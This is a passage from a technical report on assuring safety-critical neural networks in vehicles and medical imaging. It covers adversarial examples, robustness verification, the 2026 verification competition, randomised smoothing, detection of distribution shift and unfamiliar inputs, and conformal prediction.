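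Situation coverage is the more useful measure for a safety case because an assessor can compare it with the operational design domain and object if a condition is missing. However, it has no accepted threshold and cannot reveal a condition that nobody has listed.

### Explaining single decisions

If assessors could find out why a network produced an output, they might be able to check the reasons as they check a program's logic. LIME, a common method for explaining outputs, hides different parts of an image, records how the output changes, and highlights the parts that mattered most.

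Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad network to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 people who had studied machine learning, ten trusted the network after seeing its answers, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. An explanation could similarly reveal that the imaging device relies on a hospital's printed label instead of the patient's tissue.

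Explanations are therefore useful for finding faults and investigating accidents. They are less useful as evidence that a whole system is safe, partly because they may not describe what the network really did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers in networks with random ones, and some explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the image.

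Inspection is also too slow, and Alexander and colleagues conclude that people will never be able to examine enough decisions. An inspector who spent five minutes on each decision could check about 20,000 in a working year. A camera recording 30 frames a second supplies the shuttle's network with that many images in eleven minutes. A sample of 20,000 can reveal a common fault, such as the reliance on snow, but may miss a rare one.

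### Examining machines like people

A short driving test, like the one people take, might seem a fair way to license driverless cars. Nevada tried something close to this in 2012, when officials rode in a Google car for about 14 miles around Las Vegas before allowing the company to test on public roads. The car passed, although Google chose the route and set limits on the weather and road conditions, and its engineers had to take control twice.

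A 14-mile driving test measures very little by itself. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles would complete the test without one about 99% of the time. Examiners can count on a 17-year-old who stops for one pedestrian to recognise another in a Halloween costume, even though the test did not include one, but they cannot count on a network to do the same. Alexander and colleagues also apply this objection to proposals modelled on how guide dogs are trained and tested.

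Mistakenly approving driving software can also do more harm than mistakenly passing a human driver, because a company can copy the software into thousands of cars.

An examination can still justify refusing a licence, for example to a car that runs a red light during the test. It can also show that a car follows local traffic rules under the tested conditions. To justify approval, examiners would need a much larger and partly secret set of situations, including ones that people find easy and networks find hard. This would be independent verification with situation coverage, and it would have the same difficulty of showing how many situations are enough.

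### Libraries for running neural networks

The libraries of safety-critical quality that were missing in 2018 now partly exist. Developers use one library to train a network and often another to run it in the product. Libraries for running networks have progressed further. They mostly multiply and add numbers in a fixed order, so engineers can specify these operations exactly and test the code with established methods.

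The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, offers a version of its TensorRT software for safety-related vehicle systems, with only a subset of the usual operations. ACETONE, a tool published in 2022 by researchers from Airbus and French institutes, turns a trained network into plain C code with predictable timing, so engineers can apply the usual timing analysis. Neither supports every network that developers can build with the popular general-purpose libraries, so a team may have to simplify its network to use them.

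The popular training libraries still do not come with the evidence that assessors expect of safety-critical software. A bug in a training library can produce a worse network, but the risk is limited because the final tests are run on the finished network itself. Subtle damage could still go undetected, since no test covers every input.

Moving a network from one library to another can also change its answers. To save memory and time, developers often round each weight to one of 256 values instead of storing it as one of several billion. This rounding could change the result for a borderline scan from *Treatment* to *All-Clear*. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the hardware and library that the product will use.

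The remaining work on libraries depends mainly on cost and demand, so this problem still counts as solved. But a network that learned a wrong diagnosis from bad data will still produce it, even if the library that runs the network is flawless.

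## Small input changes and proofs about neural networks

A neural network can score well on independent test data and still change its answer when its input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58% confidence and adjusted its pixels very slightly. The new picture looks the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. An equally small change to a scan could change a network's output from *Treatment* to *All-Clear*.

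### How small changes add up

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel value affects the score for the right answer, then shift every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose a picture has 150,000 values, and changing any one of them by one brightness step out of 255 moves the score by 0.0001. Shifting them all by one step in the harmful direction lowers the score by 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.04, so testing with random noise reveals very little about adversarial examples.

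The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to answer them correctly. Alexander and colleagues thought in 2018 that this might give some protection. They also pointed out that there was no accepted list of the typical errors of neural networks, with ways to detect and correct each one.

Attacking a defence is not a reliable way to tell whether it works. Anish Athalye and colleagues (2018) designed new attacks against nine published defences and defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had seemed strong only because earlier attacks were weak. Researchers therefore want proofs that no small input change, up to a given size, can fool the network.

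### Stickers on a stop sign

Changing individual pixels requires access to the camera's data, but an attacker can also change the object in front of the camera. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They calculated the stickers' positions so that a network would read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit, though a driver would still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The network made this mistake in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

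The researchers had trained this network themselves, and it was not part of a working car. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function, but overall success rates were much lower than expected from the earlier research. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack that hides the sign in later frames comes too late.

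### What a robustness proof claims

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. With a limit of ε = 2/255, each red, green and blue value can change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even a small image then has too many variants to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all together.

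Interval bounds are the simplest way to do this. The following invented network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score = a − b

The network outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive. For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, a is 3, b is 1 and the score is 2. To check whether a small input change could alter the output, engineers replace each input with a range and work forwards through the network, using the worst case at each step.

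| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.4 | Range for ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| a | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| b | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| Score | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

For ε = 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. This is positive, which proves that the network outputs "stop sign" for every input in the region.

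For ε = 0.6, the calculation gives a lowest score of −0.4, which is inconclusive. It combines the smallest a with the largest b, but these can't occur together, because a is smallest when x₁ is 1.4 and b is largest when x₁ is 2.6. The method doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, so its range is wider than the real one. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

### Exact solvers

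An exact solver can settle the question for ε = 0.6 by checking two cases, one with the second neuron on and one with it off. The first neuron is always on because its input is always positive.

If the second neuron is on, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If it is off, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust after all. For ε = 1.1, a solver would find a real counterexample at x₁ = 2, x₂ = −0.1, where the score is 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2.

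Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, whereas bounding methods are faster but may fail to decide (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). The best tools therefore combine the two by calculating bounds first, dividing the problem only where the bounds are too loose, and recalculating the bounds for each part.

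### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network's five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for turning left or right, weakly or strongly, or not at all.

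Guy Katz and colleagues presented an exact solver called Reluplex in 2017 and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It proved most of the other properties too, but it also found violations, and some checks never finished. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could verify.

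These proofs cover whole ranges of encounters, while proofs of local robustness cover only inputs close to one example. This is possible because each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as limits on distance and angle, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as limits on pixel values.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, whose organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which a tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results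 on six sets of questions.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, transformer design | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
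| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance questions come from the Reluplex work. In 2017, attempts to answer some of them took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186, many in a few seconds each.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 questions allowed a change to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, yet the winner left more than a third of their questions unanswered. The numbers also do not measure how robust such networks usually are, because the designers of several sets removed pictures for which simple methods could already prove robustness.

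The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to driverless cars. Two of the three networks read over 95% of German test signs correctly. The test cases allowed each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 steps. No tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the winning tool found counterexamples in 36.

Verification tools can be wrong. The judges recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples from that set, so false proofs may go unnoticed there. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did for conventional code.

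Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, which can change an answer very close to the boundary. A proof also applies only to the network that the tool analysed, so if developers then round the weights to fit the network into a product, they need a new proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network, so it works for networks of any size. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture can alter the vote only slightly. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter calculated how much in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies would receive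 the winning answer, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15.

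This guarantee is statistical because the system tries only a sample of the possible noise. At 99.9% confidence, there is up to one chance in 1,000 that it overestimates p for a particular picture and reports a radius that is too large. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single copy.

The radius measures distance differently from the interval example, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On a picture with 150,000 values, a radius of 1.5 allows an attacker to change every value by only about one step out of 255, or a few values by a lot.

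Randomized smoothing also takes a lot of computation. If a camera records 30 frames a second, classifying 100,000 copies of each frame means three million classifications a second. Researchers are working on versions that need less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests one on two small, inexpensive computers.

### Accuracy with and without a proof

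Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Konstantin Kaulen trained several networks to be easy to verify and contributed them to the competition. He describes them as state of the art. The table gives the best certified result for each setting. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes.

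| Picture set | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

In the first row, the tool reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on another 6.6% of the pictures, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), networks designed to limit how quickly their output can change do better in the second setting.

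Smoothing gives similar results on larger pictures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, a standard set of full-size photographs, and an accuracy of 72.3% on unchanged photographs.

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network that still classified about 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when a standard collection of attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. That is twice the certified accuracy in the table, but it is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against all attacks of that size, because a better attack might succeed on more pictures.

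Developers have to choose between these two kinds of result when they train a network. Melis and colleagues explain that adversarial training usually produces networks that are more accurate but hard to verify, while training on worst-case bounds makes proofs easier but lowers ordinary accuracy. Surprisingly, training with crude interval bounds tends to work better than with tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make optimisation harder. Most recent methods therefore combine adversarial examples with interval bounds.

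This trade-off is itself a safety problem for a hospital. A network that misdiagnoses more ordinary scans in exchange for guarantees against rare, deliberate changes could harm more patients than it protects.

### Why a robust network can still be unsafe

Local robustness requires only that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly, so a device that answers *All-Clear* for every scan is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy also requires the answer to be right, but engineers can check this only for labelled test pictures. When the shuttle meets a new scene, a proof could establish that a small change would not alter the network's answer, but that answer might be wrong.

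A proof also covers only a tiny region compared with ordinary variation. If fog blends every pixel equally with a light grey of brightness 200, a dark coat with a brightness of 40 appears at 120. That change of 80 steps is ten times the largest change in the table. A picture of a new type of delivery vehicle is not a small alteration of any picture in the test set. Naturally occurring unfamiliar inputs like these need other methods.

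Making ε larger would not solve this, because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. For example, a faint tumour could be only six brightness steps darker than the tissue around it. With ε = 8/255, the region around this scan includes a scan with no visible tumour. A network that is provably robust over this region must give both scans the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Similarly, when Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, some no longer showed the original object clearly. The researchers estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked pictures.

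Results about a network are also hard to extend to the whole vehicle. Leahy and colleagues give the example of the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Following it involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding to stop and stopping, and engineers describe each step in different terms. They may be able to verify one step, but combining the results into a claim about the whole system is hard. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that proofs of robustness around individual inputs do not provide evidence that the system is robust. They want researchers to develop properties that would support a specific claim in a safety case, and think this is possible in principle for planning components.

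### Camera movements, slanted digits and moving vehicles

Some of the competition's questions replace pixel changes with more realistic ones to help narrow these gaps. One set covers movements of an indoor robot's camera. Tools proved 93 of its 100 cases, but the permitted movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre, which the shuttle travels in less than a millionth of a second at 15 m/s.

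Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools have to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases and proved 64. The same approach might work for fog if a network could generate realistic fog. The proof would cover only the fog that this network can produce, so somebody would still have to show that real fog looks the same.

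Researchers also try to verify closed-loop systems, in which the network's output affects its next input. For example, a steering command changes what the camera sees next. A small error could therefore grow over time, even if each command looks reasonable.

One example is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. Its designers joined it to a picture-generating network, so the combined network needs only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The competition's tools proved in 59 of 60 cases that the steering command stays close to the output of a simple formula, which engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's path. The proof again depends on how well the generated pictures match real camera pictures.

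Another set of 80 questions concerns a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its designers define an energy-like quantity and try to prove that the controller always reduces it, which would mean that the drone settles at its target. Two tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. The network has only 275 adjustable numbers and includes a learned approximation of how the drone flies in two dimensions. The proof may not hold if the real drone behaves differently from this approximation, for example in a gust of wind.

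### Small control networks and large perception networks

Proof is already practical for small control networks. Their few inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can state the required behaviour for a whole range of conditions, and current tools can often check it in seconds. Industry has begun to take an interest. Three networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition predict how much longer an aircraft part will last, and seven tools settled all 62 questions about them. The company also published a report with EASA in 2023 on using formal methods in learning assurance.

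Even so, the published evidence comes mainly from research and benchmarks, and assessors do not yet have a record of accepting such proofs for systems in service. The problem therefore remains unsolved for small networks too, though close to being solved. A developer who cannot wait may be able to avoid the problem by keeping the conventional version, such as the original collision-avoidance table.

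Faster tools could prove local robustness in more cases for large perception networks, but they could not prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write that requirement down. Developers can use robustness proofs as supporting evidence that a network resists one kind of attack, and they can use counterexamples to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

Both versions of the problem are specific to autonomy. Differences too small to see do not change a radiologist's diagnosis, and a driver recognises a stop sign with stickers on it. People can be deceived in other ways, but licensing already accounts for ordinary human perception. The output of conventional code can also change sharply after a small change in input, as when a reading crosses a limit, but engineers chose that limit and can test values on either side of it.

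## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Even without deliberate alteration, a scan from a new type of scanner may differ from every training image by far more than a robustness proof covers. The imaging device will still give one of its three answers, but its test results do not show how often its answers for such scans will be right.

A test score is an average over the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the device is right on 99% of adults' scans and 80% of children's. If one test scan in 20 came from a child, the score is about 98%. In a clinic where half the patients are children, the same device is right only about 90% of the time.

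### Three kinds of shift

Alexander and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the data a system receives in use can differ from the data used to develop it. In the table, x is an image, y is its correct answer, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given image.

| Shift | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter images | The images, p(x) | The right answer for a given image, p(y given x) |
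| Prior probability shift | An outbreak raises the share of ill patients | The proportions of outcomes, p(y) | How ill and healthy patients' scans look, p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | A new form of the disease looks like a harmless scar | The right answer for a given image, p(y given x) | Possibly the images themselves |

An outbreak can make the device more dangerous without changing its error rates for ill or healthy patients. In the earlier example, the device detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly sends 5% of healthy ones for treatment. At those rates, about one *All-Clear* in 940 is wrong when one patient in 100 is ill, and about one in 87 is wrong when one patient in ten is ill.

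Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the images. If the new disease looks exactly like a scar, the hospital will discover it only by following up patients who received an *All-Clear*.

### Testing whether a batch has shifted

The hospital has two separate tasks. It needs to know whether last month's scans as a group differ from the test scans, and whether the current patient's scan is unlike anything in the training data.

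For the first task it can use a two-sample test, which estimates how likely two collections would be to differ at least as much as they do if both came from the same source. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several versions of this test on images and found that the best overall compared the network's outputs instead of the pixels.

1. The hospital runs the network on 1,000 stored test scans and 200 recent ones, and records the network's probability for each of the three answers.
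2. For each answer, software finds the largest gap between the two collections' cumulative curves. If 60% of the stored scans but 75% of the recent ones have an *All-Clear* probability below 0.9, the gap at that point is 0.15.
3. The software calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. Three comparisons give three opportunities for a false alarm, so the hospital divides its permitted false-alarm rate by three. For an overall rate of 5%, any gap above about 0.12 triggers the alarm.

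The gap of 0.15 therefore counts as a shift. With only 50 recent scans, the limit would be about 0.22, and the same gap would not count as one. If the hospital ran the test on a new batch every day, it could expect up to 18 false alarms a year.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Their best method detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. From 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Removing examples of one class changes the proportions of the classes, as a disease outbreak does, and the method detected this change in 7% of cases from 100 images and 70% from 10,000. A hospital might therefore diagnose thousands of patients before such a test revealed an outbreak.

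The test can also detect differences that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for two decades: the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest training a second network to tell old images from new, asking an expert to label the new images it identifies most confidently, and checking the original network's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

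### Deciding whether one input is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether a particular scan is unfamiliar, which a batch test cannot do. The detector usually calculates one number from the trained network's response and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold.

The simplest score-based detector raises an alarm when the network's highest probability falls below a threshold. Developers run it on familiar scans kept out of training and choose a threshold that 95% of those scans pass. If the threshold is 0.70, a scan with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 triggers an alarm because its highest probability is only 0.55. The detector can miss unfamiliar inputs because networks can be very confident about inputs unlike any in their training data, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444*.

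A distance-based detector uses the numbers the network computes just before its final answer, called features. Suppose there are only two features, though real networks have hundreds or more. For the *All-Clear* training scans, the first feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two new scans, with features (4, 5) and (2, 7), are both two units from the average. Dividing by the standard deviations gives distances of 2 and 4, so the second scan is more unusual. The detector repeats this for each possible answer and keeps the smallest distance. If the alarm threshold is 2.5, which 95% of familiar scans fall below, and neither new scan is closer to another answer's average, only the second scan triggers an alarm. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

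Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar scans. Among 100,000 scans, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the hospital would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. The stricter threshold this requires would miss more unfamiliar scans.

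### What current detectors miss

Assuming that a detector will catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs is optimistic. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a network that recognises 1,000 classes of object. The table gives the lowest miss rate any detector achieved on each of five sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images.

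| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked to exclude familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| Species | 40.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, the new set | 65.0% |

The new set contains 655 photographs from ImageNet, the collection that defines the 1,000 classes. People had given each photograph a label from those classes, but experts later established that the photographs show something else. One labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. The set is hard by construction and does not represent ordinary use, but it resembles the hospital's worst case, a rare disease that looks like a common one. At a 65% miss rate, with one scan in 1,000 unfamiliar, only about 0.7% of alarms would be for unfamiliar scans.

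Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to written descriptions, which can compare a photograph with the names of unfamiliar things as well as familiar ones. The best network still missed 51% when given lists of similar-looking things that a language model had suggested, but only 6% when given the names of the things actually in the photographs. The networks could therefore usually separate the images, but only if they were given the right names in advance, which a hospital can't do for a disease that nobody has described.

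The table also overstates how well a detector would do in practice, because it uses the best one for each set, and a developer has to choose before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear. A detector's performance on one set is a poor guide to its performance on another. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also uses written descriptions, missed 18% of a set of textures but 61% of NINCO. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, on small photographs, the highest-probability and Mahalanobis detectors each missed about half of the unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones and about a third of those that did not.

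Recognising unfamiliar inputs is difficult even under controlled imaging conditions. Krumpl and colleagues collected over three million pictures from a prototype sorting machine that drops food past a camera, with fixed lighting and a plain blue background. They tried 22 detectors and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for objects very different from the food the network was trained on.

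### When detection can be learned

Some of these failures reflect a limit on what any detector can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method trained only on familiar data will approach the lowest achievable error as the amount of data grows. They proved that in some circumstances no method can. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they explain that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data can make detection unlearnable, and that it can be unlearnable even without overlap. They also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

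However many familiar scans the developers collect, there will be gaps between them. A scan that falls in one of these gaps might show an ordinary variation or a new disease, and the developers cannot tell which from the familiar scans alone.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this problem can be solved if every unfamiliar scan is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any scan within τ of a training scan and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar scan, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. The amount of data needed may differ greatly between sources of scans, unless the familiar scans all lie within a region of known size. For real diseases nobody knows τ, and a new disease could look almost the same as an old one.

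### Two medical models in use

A hospital can also measure shift by checking a model's answers against what happened to patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) did this for a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time, but its developer had reported 76% to 83%. The study did not establish how much of this difference came from differences between patients. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from the developer, which changes which patients count as having it.

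In British breast screening, the data shifted between a study of old records and live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. The new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold above which the system treats a mammogram as suspicious.

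This second study supports running a model silently at each new site before relying on it, because even good results on more than 100,000 local records had not established the right threshold for live use. It is not evidence that patients were harmed.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

A device could also indicate uncertainty by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To get a 95% guarantee, the hospital would take the following steps.

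1. It collects 999 scans with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each scan, it subtracts the network's probability for the correct answer from 1. A high result means that the network gave the correct answer little support.
3. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 950th. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new scan, it keeps every answer whose probability is at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

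A scan with probabilities of 0.75 for *All-Clear*, 0.22 for *Treatment* and 0.03 for *Re-Image* then produces a set of two answers, and a radiologist has to choose between them.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new scan and the 999 others were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new scan's result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 950. This holds even for a poor network, although the sets it produces are larger.

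The 95% is an average over all patients. If one patient in 100 is ill, the sets could omit the right answer for every ill patient and still contain it for 95% of patients overall. The hospital can avoid this by calculating a separate limit for each diagnosis, if it has enough scans of ill patients.

A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. If a new scanner produces blurrier images, the limit of 0.80 might cover only 85% of patients, and the device would not alert anyone to the change. Separate limits for each diagnosis still work in an outbreak, because the disease becomes more common but ill patients' scans look the same as before. For a new scanner, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed that giving more weight to stored scans that resemble current ones can restore the guarantee. To do this, the hospital has to know how much more or less common each kind of image has become, and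 its stored scans have to include every kind. For a new form of disease, the hospital needs newly diagnosed cases.

### What to do after an alarm

The shuttle can hand control to a backup controller when a detector raises an alarm, but the imaging device has no safe default. *Re-Image* helps if the patient moved during the scan, but not if the scanner itself is unfamiliar. The only other option is to send the scan to a radiologist. With 200 scans a day and the rates in the earlier example, radiologists would get about ten referrals a day, but only one every five or six days would be a scan that really is unfamiliar. Radiologists who find nothing unusual in fifty referrals may stop looking carefully, as other supervisors of reliable machines do. If the detector misses an unfamiliar scan, the patient still receives a diagnosis that nobody checks.

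An alarm about a whole batch comes too late for the patients in it. The hospital should stop relying on the device until it finds the cause, and have radiologists review the scans taken since the earliest date the shift could have started.

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, checking 30 camera frames a second, would raise 1.5 false alarms every second, so a moving vehicle needs a less drastic response than stopping at every alarm. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a graded approach for an unmanned aircraft taxiing in a simulator. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline. A separate statistical model combines the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier position to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within two metres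 of the line. When a monitor detects an unfamiliar image, the model gives that image less weight. The aircraft could slow down or stop if the probability fell too low.

The limit for stopping needs to be set carefully. The model divides the runway's width into nine ranges, seven of which are within two metres of the line, so if it had no useful information and treated all nine as equally likely, it would still give a 78% probability of being within two metres.

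### The 2018 forecast

Alexander and colleagues considered checking for distribution shift close to solved. They described it as comparing two statistical distributions, and thought the techniques existed but engineers still had to work out how to use them adequately where safety was at stake. They wanted the data encountered in use, both single images and collections, to be statistically indistinguishable from the data used in development.

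For batches, the forecast was right about the techniques but overestimated agreement on their use. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a poor requirement. A small batch can meet it because the test is too weak to detect a dangerous difference, while a very large batch can fail because of a harmless difference, such as slanted sixes. Assessors need to agree which differences matter and how quickly a test must find them, but neither question has a generally accepted answer.

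The forecast was wrong for single images. Eight years later, the best detectors still miss most of the unfamiliar images in the hardest benchmark, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that one general detector will ever be enough.

How far monitoring can help depends on what operators can check without a learned component.

| Setting | Conventional checks | Unfamiliar inputs that remain |
|---|---|---|
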